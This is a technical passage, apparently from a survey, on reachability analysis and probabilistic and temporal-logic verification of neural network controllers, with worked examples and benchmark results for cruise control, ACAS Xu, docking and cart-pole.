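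Relaxing all the binary weights in Zhang and Xu's original encoding does not always produce the convex hull of the reachable set, although they state as a theorem that it does. Take a layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. The convex hull of its outputs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). At x = −0.5 both outputs are 0, but relaxing the first neuron allows it to output up to 0.25 there. The cut for the second neuron still allows that neuron to output 0, so the relaxed set contains (0.25, 0), which is outside the triangle.

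A relaxation that equals the convex hull can be large. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) computes one for a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that stands in for an obstacle map. The hull of the obstacles has 2,047 generators and 1,792 equalities, while the exact graph of the whole network needs at most 82 continuous weights, 20 binary weights and 60 equalities.

The other simplification eliminates a continuous weight by solving an equality for it and substituting the result everywhere else, but this drops the weight's limits of −1 and 1. Eliminating ξ₃ from the neuron above, for example, would allow an output of 0 for an input of 2, so the set would include cases where the invented controller does not brake at all.

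Zhang and Xu tried their reduction method on one step of a lateral dynamics model with four state variables. Computing the exact set took 0.062 seconds. The reduced set was 8% larger. It took 0.079 seconds because the program builds the exact set first, so the reduction could save time only in later steps.

### Running the loop backwards

The N-step backward reachable set of a target contains every state from which the system reaches the target in N steps. If the target is the unsafe region and none of its backward reachable sets for up to N steps intersects the initial set, the system is safe for N steps.

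The quantized analysis of ACAS Xu could run the plant backwards but had to round states to grid cells to deal with the networks. A ReLU network has no inverse, since many inputs can produce the same output. Hybrid zonotopes do not need one, because the equalities that describe the network's graph work in both directions. With H for the set of pairs (x, u) that the network allows, the one-step backward set of a target S is

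{ x : (x, u) ∈ H for some u, and Ax + Bu ∈ S }.

The program takes H, adds one equality per state variable to require that the next state lie in S, and keeps only the coordinates of x. The result is another hybrid zonotope, which becomes the target set for the previous time step.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a double integrator with hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The acceleration had to stay between −1 and 1, and clipping it to this range takes two more ReLU neurons, for a total of 17. The state region and the target are boxes with two generators each, so after five steps the set has

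5 × (2 + 4 × 17) + 2 = 352 continuous weights,

5 × 17 = 85 binary weights, and 5 × (3 × 17 + 2) = 265 equalities.

Building all five sets took 0.045 seconds, since it only involves arranging matrices. Solving the mixed-integer programs that proved the system safe took 0.639 seconds. Two earlier methods that compute backward boxes with linear programs took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, and both falsely indicated that the system could be unsafe. On a ground robot with four state variables, building the sets took 0.012 seconds and checking safety took 0.745 seconds.

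The disadvantage of backward analysis is that the program must first choose a region that contains all the relevant states. In the double-integrator test, this region stretched from −40 to 40 in both position and velocity. More neurons can switch over such a region than over a small initial set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore recommends forward analysis for safety proofs and backward analysis for finding the initial states that lead to a violation.

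### Recurrent networks

The same paper extends the method to recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. Its program builds a set of pairs, each containing a first state and the state at step t. Restricting the first state to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the state at step t to a target gives the backward reachable set.

Only unstable neurons receive binary weights. The program identifies them with CROWN, a fast method based on linear bounds, because computing exact ranges would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron. If the user limits the number of binary weights, the program relaxes the neurons with the smallest triangles.

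The main test involves two carts with springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units was trained to imitate the carts, and another with eight was trained to imitate their controller. The number of unstable neurons rose from three at the second step to nine at the fifth, so the exact set could contain up to 512 polytopes. Allowing only two binary weights reduced that maximum to four but made the computed sets visibly larger. The paper gives no running times.

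The exact sets describe the two trained networks connected in a loop. The paper does not bound the difference between the first network and the carts it models, so a safety proof for this loop would not cover the carts.

### Nonlinear plants

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent a curved function exactly. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) instead enclose the plant's nonlinear functions in a chain of polytopes. They do the same for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

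One way to build the enclosure, based on special ordered sets, joins points on the curve with straight lines and adds an error band of constant height. Another uses OVERT, a tool that finds separate piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, so the enclosure can be thinner in some places than in others. With five breakpoints, the first method needs 12 continuous weights, four binary weights and nine equalities. OVERT needs 16 continuous weights, four binary weights and ten equalities, but its enclosure is usually tighter.

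The first enclosure must cover the entire state region. The algorithm then computes a backward set, finds the smallest box around the part that matters, and builds a new enclosure over that box. A smaller box reduces the enclosure's error. For the function x², halving the range with the same number of straight pieces cuts the error to a quarter. Each round requires solving more mixed-integer programs to find the boxes, and the final set is still an over-approximation.

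### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward computation in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Their program computes most steps forward from the initial set and the last few backward from the unsafe or goal region, then compares the sets where the two computations meet.

With disturbances, there are two kinds of backward set. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) + w, where w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [0, 1]. States from −0.1 to 1.1 may reach the target in one step, but only states from 0.1 to 0.9 are guaranteed to reach it. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, the program needs an outer set, which over-approximates the states that may reach that region. The last forward set must not touch any outer set, and the earlier forward sets must avoid the unsafe region. To prove that the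 system reaches a goal, the last forward set must lie inside an inner set, which contains only states that are guaranteed to reach the goal.

FABRIC uses boxes for these sets, not hybrid zonotopes. It encloses the plant's nonlinear functions in unions of polytopes and encodes these and the network as mixed-integer constraints. It then minimises and maximises each state variable to get the outer box. Repeating the calculation with this box as the new state region made the outer sets for an aircraft attitude controller about 200 times smaller.

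For an inner set, the most successful method samples points from the outer box and keeps those whose forward sets land inside the goal. It then fits the largest box it can into the convex hull of these points. States between the samples may miss the goal, so the program checks the whole box with a forward analysis before accepting it.

Small, medium and large controllers were trained for three systems from the yearly competition, and the table shows the medium ones. A forward-only run checks both the goal and the unsafe region, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

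| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only (s) | FABRIC, goal (s) | FABRIC, unsafe region (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC's two runs together took less than half as long as forward analysis, but they took almost twice as long on the attitude controller and more than seven times as long on TORA. The researchers chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating this to future work.

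The forward-only times come from another method based on mixed-integer programs, so the comparison does not show that FABRIC is faster than tools that propagate zonotopes or Taylor models. Three such tools each took at most 11 seconds on the unicycle in the 2026 competition, though they analysed a different controller. Their proofs cover continuous time, whereas FABRIC's cover only a discrete-time model.

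## Temporal rules and probabilities: cruise control with ProbStars

Most of the analyses so far check whether any reachable state is unsafe. Some requirements also depend on order and timing, such as a rule that a car that gets too close to the one ahead must restore a safe distance within a second. Knowing that the reachable set touches the unsafe region at one moment does not show whether the car breaks this rule. An engineer may also want to know how often a violation occurs, but a controller that fails from one starting state in a million gets the same "falsified" verdict as one that always fails.

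*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python tool that addresses both problems. The tool assigns a probability distribution to the weights of a star set and checks temporal rules on the resulting sets.

### Rules about order and timing

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Its simplest formulas are inequalities on the state, such as m ≥ 0, where m is the spare distance in the cruise-control benchmark:

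m = x_lead − x_ego − 10 − 1.4v_ego.

Temporal operators specify when a formula must hold. Always[a,b] requires it at every step from a to b, and eventually[a,b] requires it at at least one of those steps. The formula φ until[a,b] ψ requires ψ at some step from a to b and φ at every step before that one.

The cruise-control specification from the earlier case, checked at the control steps, is always[0,50] m ≥ 0. Ten control periods last one second, so the rule about restoring a safe distance is

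always[0,30] eventually[0,10] m ≥ 0.

Checking this rule takes 40 steps of a trajectory, because the last ten-step window starts at step 30.

STL also gives each trajectory a number, its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule with some margin and negative if it breaks the rule.

| Formula | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 0 | m(k) |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
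| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ from step k + a to step k + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ from step k + a to step k + b |

If the spare distance m is 5, −2 and 3 metres at three steps, "always m ≥ 0" has robustness −2, the minimum, and "eventually m ≥ 0" has robustness 5, the maximum. The robustness of an "until" formula combines minima and maxima.

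### Stars with a probability

A ProbStar is a star set whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which the predicate truncates. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines its probability as

Pr(Cα ≤ d), with α ~ N(μ, Σ),

where Cα ≤ d is the predicate, μ is the mean of the weights and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the share of the Gaussian that lies inside the predicate, and it is less than 1 even for the initial set. For a single weight limited to three standard deviations on either side of its mean, it is 0.9973.

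The exact method passes a ProbStar through a ReLU network in the same way as an ordinary star. The ProbStar's distribution stays the same because its weights still represent the initial state. The probability of an output star is therefore the probability of the inputs that lead to it.

In the two-neuron network worked by hand, inputs that violate u ≤ 1.5 cover about 14% of the input square, so the violation probability is also about 14% if both inputs are uniformly distributed. If each input follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, the probability falls to about 1.1%, because the violating inputs lie near the edge x₁ = 1. A violation probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the input distribution.

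The Gaussian probability of a general polytope in several dimensions has no simple formula, so a program has to estimate it numerically. The probabilities can therefore contain errors even when the sets are exact.

### From a rule to limits on the weights

ProbStar temporal logic evaluates a rule on a trace, a sequence of ProbStars X₀, X₁, …, X_T, one for each step. When a neuron splits a set, the trace branches into two. All the sets in a trace share the same weights α, so conditions at different steps become inequalities on α that the program can combine in one predicate.

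The translation has two stages. The program first rewrites the rule in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives in which each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold. It then substitutes the sets of each trace, which turns every alternative into a ProbStar. StarV rewrites until in terms of always and eventually. For example, φ until[0,2] ψ has three alternatives:

- ψ at step 0;
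- φ at step 0 and ψ at step 1;
- φ at steps 0 and 1 and ψ at step 2.

The one-dimensional loop from the opening example, which halves the state at every step, shows the whole calculation. Let the initial state be x = α, between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, and let the rule be

eventually[1,2] (0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.3).

The first alternative is that x(1) lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second is that x(2) lies in the same range. The controller's two ReLU neurons split the initial set at zero, which gives two traces. In the trace with α ≤ 0, the state never becomes positive, so neither alternative can hold. In the other trace, x(1) = 0.5α and x(2) = 0.25α, so each alternative restricts α to an interval.

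| Condition | Limits on α | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In the strip at step 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2383 |
| In the strip at step 2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.1137 |
| In the strip at both steps | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0791 |

Adding the first two probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the program subtracts it once:

0.2383 + 0.1137 − 0.0791 = 0.2729.

This is also the probability that α lies between 0.2 and 1. A program that treated the two steps as independent would get 0.325. If the rule used "always" instead of "eventually", its probability would be 0.0791.

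With n alternatives, the exact formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is more than a million for 20 alternatives. StarV also has a mode that takes less computation and gives only a lower and an upper bound. The largest single probability is always a lower bound, and the sum of the probabilities is always an upper bound. In the example, these are 0.238 and 0.352.

Some rules produce too many alternatives to list. The rule about restoring a safe distance within a second allows 11 choices at each of 31 steps, so expanding it directly gives 11³¹ (about 2 × 10³²) alternatives before any simplification.

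### Turning the rule into a network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, had earlier found a way to check STL rules with ordinary reachability tools. They turn the rule itself into a ReLU network. This is possible because robustness consists of minima and maxima, and four ReLU neurons can compute a minimum:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

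The first two terms add up to x + y and the last two to −|x − y|. Changing the signs of the last two terms gives the maximum.

The network finds the minimum of many values by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the smaller values in pairs, and so on until one remains. For "always" over steps 0 to 50, this takes 50 comparisons, or 200 neurons, in six rounds. The depth of the rule's network therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

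A second network computes the trajectory. It contains one copy of the controller and the plant for each step, plus linear neurons that carry all earlier states forward, because the rule may depend on them. For a controller with 100 neurons, 50 steps require 5,000 controller neurons. Connecting the two networks gives a single network whose input is the initial state and whose only output is the robustness. If a reachability tool finds a positive lower bound on that output, every trajectory satisfies the rule.

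This construction requires a ReLU controller and a plant that is linear or itself a ReLU network. For other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the robustness, which limits how much the robustness can change per unit of distance between initial states. Suppose this constant is 2 and every initial state lies within 0.1 of a sampled one. If every sample has a robustness above 0.2, the whole initial set satisfies the rule.

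### The cruise-control comparison

Tran and colleagues compared both methods on the cruise-control network from the yearly competition, using a temporal rule from the neurosymbolic study.

| Steps | StarV: probability | StarV: time (s) | Neurosymbolic: robustness | Neurosymbolic: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 |
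| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 |

StarV was 7 to 15 times as fast. Tran and colleagues attribute this to computing the reachable sets separately from the rule. StarV can also reuse the same traces for another rule, whereas the neurosymbolic method has to build and analyse a new network. The neurons that compute minima and maxima in that network can also be unstable and cause further splits. A neuron that receives x − y is unstable whenever either x or y could be the smaller value.

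The neurosymbolic robustness is positive for every initial state, so if both methods analysed the same initial set, the car obeys the rule from every state in it. The satisfaction probability must then be 0.9512 rather than 1 because almost 5% of the Gaussian lies outside the initial set, not because the car breaks the rule in almost 5% of cases.

The number itself supports this reading. Four quantities vary at the start, namely the positions and speeds of the two cars. A Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and

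0.98758⁴ = 0.9512.

The StarV paper does not explain the figure, so the cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations is an inference. That cut-off would also explain why the probability stays the same from 10 to 50 steps. Dividing by the probability of the initial set gives a satisfaction probability of 1.

The robustness values also seem to show how many metres the car has to spare, which the probability does not show. With the initial ranges of the yearly competition, the spare distance one step after the start runs from about 26.9 to 48.2 m, which matches the first three intervals.

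Tran's slides also contain a cruise-control rule with a more informative probability:

eventually[0,T] always[0,5] (the distance is unsafe).

The formula describes a bad event, in which the distance stays unsafe for six steps in a row.

| T | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The last two rows contradict each other if the runs differ only in T. The longer period contains the shorter one, so an "eventually" rule cannot become less likely to hold. Either the settings changed between the runs or at least one of the intervals is wrong, which makes the narrow bounds less convincing.

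StarV's temporal analysis of control loops requires a feedforward network and a linear, discrete-time plant, so its cruise-control model cannot include air drag. It checks rules only at discrete time steps and up to a fixed time. The tool scales much further on linear systems without a network, and it checked temporal rules on nine of these with up to 10,000 state variables.

### How often the aircraft networks fail

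StarV can also compute violation probabilities for a standalone network. Tran and colleagues tested 90 queries on the ACAS Xu networks in about 24 hours on 16 cores. Each query took between 5 seconds and 2 hours.

To save time, StarV can drop every intermediate set whose probability is below a chosen threshold. The dropped sets might contain violations, so their probability counts towards the upper bound. The table shows three queries with and without this filter. A number such as 1-6 identifies one of the 45 networks.

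| Property | Network | Threshold | Output sets | Unsafe sets | Violation probability | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1-6 | None | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 |
| 2 | 1-6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 228 |
| 3 | 1-7 | None | 500 | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1-7 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.98497 to 0.98531 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 1-9 | None | 471 | 471 | 0.98924 | 7.2 |
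| 4 | 1-9 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.98924 | 5.4 |

The probabilities for properties 3 and 4 again include the truncation of the input set. If each of the five inputs is limited to three standard deviations on either side of its mean, the input set has probability

0.9973⁵ = 0.98657.

This equals the violation probability for property 3, so network 1-7 violates the property on its entire input set. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading, which leaves four varying inputs and a probability of 0.9973⁴, or 0.98924. Network 1-9 therefore also violates property 4 on its entire input set.

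Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. StarV estimates that network 1-6 violates it for about one input in 109,000. A tool that reports only whether the property holds would mark all three networks as violating it. nnenum does so in 0.9 to 1.6 seconds per query because it stops at the first violation.

StarV also gives a range for the violation probability when inputs follow the full, untruncated Gaussian. For property 2 on network 1-6, this probability is at most 0.0134. Almost all of that bound is the probability of inputs outside the analysed set, which might all be violations.

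The filter made the property 2 query almost six times as fast, but the upper bound rose to about 6,000 times the unfiltered estimate. The dropped sets had a combined probability of about 0.054 and each was below 0.00001, so there must have been more than 5,000 of them. This kind of filter works well when a few large sets hold most of the probability, but badly when a violation is rare and many small sets could contain it.

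For property 3, the filtered bounds do not contain the unfiltered result. Since the whole input set violates the property, the upper bound of 0.98531 is too low by about 0.0013. The error may not matter for a network that always fails, but an error of that size would be far larger than a probability near 10⁻⁵.

The researchers also ran ten million random inputs through each network. Every sample violated properties 3 and 4, in agreement with StarV. For property 2, the violation rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations. StarV's estimate of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ implies about 91, give or take ten, so chance cannot explain the difference. StarV may have overestimated the probabilities of the 80,621 small unsafe sets, or the random inputs may have followed a different distribution. Until someone resolves this, StarV's estimate should not be treated as exact.

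Sampling took 223 seconds for this query, less than a fifth of the time StarV took without filtering. *BaB-prob* (2025) notes that sampling works for any network but requires more samples for higher confidence. Rare violations need especially many samples. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 10% takes around 100 million, and Tran and colleagues point out that storing that many samples can exhaust a computer's memory.

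### When the distribution is uncertain

StarV needs a known Gaussian distribution over starting states, but engineers rarely know exactly how often each state occurs. The zonotopic Dempster–Shafer method instead divides the input set into pieces and assigns each piece a probability, without assuming how that probability is spread within the piece. It then passes a zonotope for each piece through the network. A piece's probability counts towards the lower bound on the probability of violation if its whole output zonotope violates the property, and towards the upper bound if any part of the zonotope does.

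For example, in the two-neuron network with the limit u ≤ 1.5, we can divide the range of x₁ into 20 strips of width 0.1 and leave x₂ undivided. With the sloping-band method, the zonotope for the strip from 0.9 to 1 gives u between 1.71 and 2.10, so every input in that strip violates the limit. For the strip from 0.3 to 0.4, the upper bound on u is 1.47, so this strip is safe, as are all those to its left. The strips from 0.4 to 0.9 remain undecided.

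| Distribution of the inputs | True violation probability | Computed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14% | 5% to 30% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1/3 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 11.4% |

The bounds are wide, but they hold for every distribution that assigns these probabilities to the strips. If the probabilities are uncertain, the program can use ranges for them and get somewhat wider bounds. Narrower pieces tighten the bounds, but their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten pieces would give 100,000 zonotopes.

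Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this approach handles many more kinds of input uncertainty than theirs and gives guaranteed results. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) finds the existing guaranteed bounds too conservative and proposes a sampling-based version. A probability box is a pair of lower and upper limits on a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a variable is at most a given value.

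Uncertainty about how the inputs depend on each other also affects the result. Suppose each of two inputs has a 50% probability of being in the upper half of its range. If they are independent, the probability that both are in the upper half is 25%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) therefore allows uncertainty in both the dependence and the distributions. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, and an imprecise copula places bounds on that function.

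### Temporal rules from sampled trajectories

All these methods need the network's weights, and for a control loop they also need equations for the plant. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled trajectories instead. It fits an ellipsoid around the sampled states at each step, then uses further samples to bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves any of these ellipsoids. The bound holds with a chosen confidence. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

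To evaluate a rule, the program finds the smallest and largest robustness of each condition over each set, then combines the resulting intervals with the usual minima and maxima. If the final interval is entirely positive, the rule holds for every trajectory inside the sets. If it contains both positive and negative values, the verdict is undefined.

Combining intervals in this way loses the dependency between conditions. For x between −1 and 1, every state satisfies "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0". But each condition has the robustness interval [−1, 1], and the maximum of the two intervals is also [−1, 1], so the verdict is undefined. ProbStars avoid this because they treat both conditions as constraints on the same weight.

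However, pacSTL can handle conditions that a star set cannot represent exactly. Krasowski and colleagues note that earlier temporal logics for polytopes and zonotopes required linear conditions, while pacSTL also allows quadratic ones, such as a limit on total speed.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller. The quadrotor had to reach a height of 0.85 m within the first second, stay above that height afterward, and never exceed 1.5 m. At every step, either its speed or its rate of rotation had to be low. They used 1,500 simulated flights to build the sets and another 1,500 to test them.

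| Method | Robustness interval | Guaranteed probability | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacSTL | 0.035 to 0.131 | 90.9% | 0.4 |
| Sampling the rule's robustness directly | 0.063 to 0.120 | 97.8% | 6.6 |

Both intervals are positive, so a new flight satisfies the rule with at least the probability shown, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Direct sampling gives the stronger guarantee because it does not have to enclose whole sets of states. But it needs new simulations for every new rule, and these took 6.1 of its 6.6 seconds. pacSTL can reuse its sets, and its 0.4 seconds do not include the time to build them. In another 150,000 simulated flights, the robustness was always inside pacSTL's interval, so the guarantee of 90.9% is cautious.

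The evaluation is also fast enough for a vehicle to run while moving. In a simulated head-on encounter between two ships, each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average. The rule described a collision risk that calls for an evasive turn. The ship could turn as soon as the upper bound became positive, which meant a risk was possible, or wait until the whole interval was positive, which meant the risk existed for every trajectory inside the sets.

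The guarantee assumes that initial states and disturbances follow the same distribution in operation as in the samples. If the wind is stronger than in the simulated flights, for instance, the 90.9% no longer applies. Krasowski and colleagues leave guarantees for changing distributions to future work. Their method can also use reachable sets computed from a model, such as those CORA computes. The robustness intervals then hold for every trajectory of the model, whatever the distribution, and can cover the time between steps.

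## Spacecraft docking, cart-pole and quadrotor: where the sets grow too large

The cruise-control proof needs only 50 passes through a small network, and its specification leaves a wide margin. Three other benchmarks in the 2026 competition are much harder to verify. The table shows the results Sasaki and colleagues report for them, with a dash where a tool has no result.

| | Docking | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
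|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Tanh | Not stated | Sigmoid |
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Passes through the network | 40 | 500 | 50 |
| CORA | Unknown, 95 s | Verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Verified, 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | – | Unknown, 6 s | Verified, 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | Verified for a smaller initial set, 7 s | – | Verified for a smaller initial set, 10 s |

Splitting at ReLU neurons made the number of sets explode on ACAS Xu, but it cannot explain the trouble with docking and the quadrotor. Their controllers use tanh and sigmoid, which are smooth and so have no corner to split at. Splitting could matter for cart-pole if its controller uses ReLU. The competition's 2024 report, by Manzanas Lopez et al., lists ReLU, linear, sigmoid and tanh as the functions used across the controllers, but doesn't specify which ones the cart-pole controller uses.

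### Docking: a very small margin

In the docking benchmark, an active spacecraft approaches a passive one. With (sₓ, s_y) for its relative position in metres and (vₓ, v_y) for its velocity, the plant is

dvₓ/dt = 3n²sₓ + 2nv_y + Fₓ/m, dv_y/dt = −2nvₓ + F_y/m,

where m is 12 kg and n is 0.001027 radians per second. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons sets the thrusts Fₓ and F_y once a second. For 40 seconds, the speed must satisfy

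√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(sₓ² + s_y²),

so the limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 m, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

The plant is linear, and without thrust each velocity component would change by less than 0.001 m/s per second. The plant is therefore not what makes the sets grow too large, as was also true in cruise control.

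Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. But in the CORA results in the same report, the reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulations look stable. CORA's plot of sₓ has an axis from −50 to 200 m. A spacecraft that obeys the speed limit can move only about 21 m in 40 seconds, so its true sₓ would stay between about 49 and 127 m.

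JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* tests both explanations. It keeps the initial positions and the speed limit, halves the velocity range to ±0.14 m/s, and verifies all 40 seconds. To check the limit, the program puts a box around each set and uses interval arithmetic to compare the highest speed in the box with the lowest limit. This check took 0.02 of the 1.9 seconds in the published run.

The nonlinear formula is therefore easy to check, even for a tool that accepts only linear constraints. The tool could replace the distance with its lower bound, (sₓ + s_y)/√2, and bound the speed by bounding the velocity in 32 evenly spaced directions. The resulting 32 linear inequalities are stricter than the original limit by only about 0.002 m/s at the nearest starting point.

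The speed limit leaves almost no room for error. At the nearest point, 99 m away, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the highest initial speed is 0.396 m/s. This margin of 0.007 m/s involves no over-approximation, because the initial set is a box. A thrust of 0.09 N in the direction of motion would use it up within one control period. The network may never command such a thrust at that speed, but JuliaReach loses the dependency between state and command, so if any state in the set leads to this thrust, the analysis also applies it to the state with the highest speed.

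Halving the velocity range makes the initial margin 28 times as large, at 0.205 m/s. The network's inputs also cover a smaller range, so we can't tell from JuliaReach's proof how much each change helped. GoTube, a statistical tool in the 2024 competition, also verified docking only after halving the initial ranges. The original margin is so small that even slight over-approximation could prevent any tool from verifying docking. But CORA's set spread over much of its plotted range, so it would also fail a much looser specification.

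### Cart-pole: 500 passes through the network

The cart-pole controller balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart along a rail. It runs every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1 of zero, and both velocities within ±0.05. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must stay within ±0.001, so the ranges of position and angle have to shrink by a factor of 100.

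CORA verified this only after reducing the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. In four dimensions, that leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume.

If each pass makes the set 2% wider than it should be, the set is 2.2 times too wide after 40 passes and 20,000 times too wide after 500. A good controller counteracts some of this by pulling the trajectories together. The table shows the computed range of the angle after 8 seconds, or 400 control periods, assuming the true range shrinks by 1.5% per period. The 1.5% and the errors in the table are invented.

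| Excess width added per pass | Growth factor per period | Angle after 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | ±0.0002 |
| 0.3% | 0.988 | ±0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.995 | ±0.013 |
| 2% | 1.005 | ±0.65 |

An excess of 1% per pass is already too much, even though the set still shrinks.

In practice the excess depends on the size of the set. When a program encloses a smooth function with a straight line, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the input range. If w is half the width of the angle's range, a simple model is

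w(k+1) = 0.985w(k) + 0.2w(k)².

When the width w starts at 0.1, it grows past 1 radian after about 90 periods, less than 2 seconds into the run. Starting from 0.04, it shrinks to about 0.0002 by 8 seconds. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is a starting width of 0.075. Such a threshold would explain why CORA can verify the small set but not the full one.

When a program loses the dependency between state and command, the pole's instability also enlarges the computed sets. With the benchmark's parameters, a small deviation from upright grows by about 11% per control period if the cart does not react. A program that pairs every command with every state has to include that growth.

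Covering the full initial set with boxes of the size that CORA verified would require three per dimension, or 81 in total. At 227 seconds each, verifying them one after another would take about five hours. The outer boxes might also fail to verify, since the pole starts further from upright there.

In 2024, GoTube verified the full cart-pole set in 40 seconds, but only with 90% confidence. Manzanas Lopez et al. point out that this result is not comparable with those of sound tools.

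### Faster controllers are harder to verify

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the cart-pole analysis more conservative. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured the effect of control frequency on an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by camera. As in the camera-based braking study, a second network generates the images from the state, here the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error.

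The analysis divides the state space into 128 × 128 cells and computes which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one control period. A cell counts as safe if no chain of these transitions leads off the runway.

| Control frequency | Cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |

The loss at the faster control rate comes from rounding each result to whole cells, as in the braking study, where slower control also made the proof easier. Nothing in these figures suggests that the faster controller steers worse. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts 87 cm sideways in a second. If the grid is about 20 m wide, each cell is about 16 cm wide. At 1 Hz, rounding adds up to 16 cm per second on each side. At 100 Hz, the aircraft drifts less than 1 cm between commands, but rounding can still add almost a whole cell each time, or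 nearly 16 m per second.

Errors in the command depend less on frequency, because over a shorter period the command acts for less time and the error does less harm. Errors that do not shrink with the period, such as those from rounding to cells, accumulate with every pass. Errors from enclosing a set in a simpler one can accumulate in the same way.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues respond by analysing a controller that updates its command continuously. The length of an analysis step then no longer depends on the control frequency. For each cell, the program works as follows:

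1. Simulate random trajectories from the cell for one time step, and draw a slightly enlarged box around their start and end points.
2. Fit a linear function of the state to the network's commands in that box, and record the largest errors above and below it.
3. Replace the network with the linear function plus a disturbance that covers those errors, and compute the reachable set with CORA.
4. If the set leaves the box during the step, enlarge the box and start again.

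This method found 84% of the cells safe, more than the analysis at 10 Hz.

The result is a proof only if the error bounds in step 2 hold for every state in the box. The researchers tried to confirm them with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80% of the cells the tools timed out or crashed, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours. The tools confirmed most of the remaining bounds and found a few violations of around 5%. Widening all the bounds by 10% reduced the safe share to 83%, but most cells remained unconfirmed. The researchers suspect that the tools often fail because the query compares the network's output with a function of its input, whereas most tools are designed for fixed limits on the output.

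Even if the bounds were confirmed, the proof would cover only continuous control, as immrax's proof does, and not a controller that runs 100 times a second.

### Quadrotor: the cost of splitting the initial set

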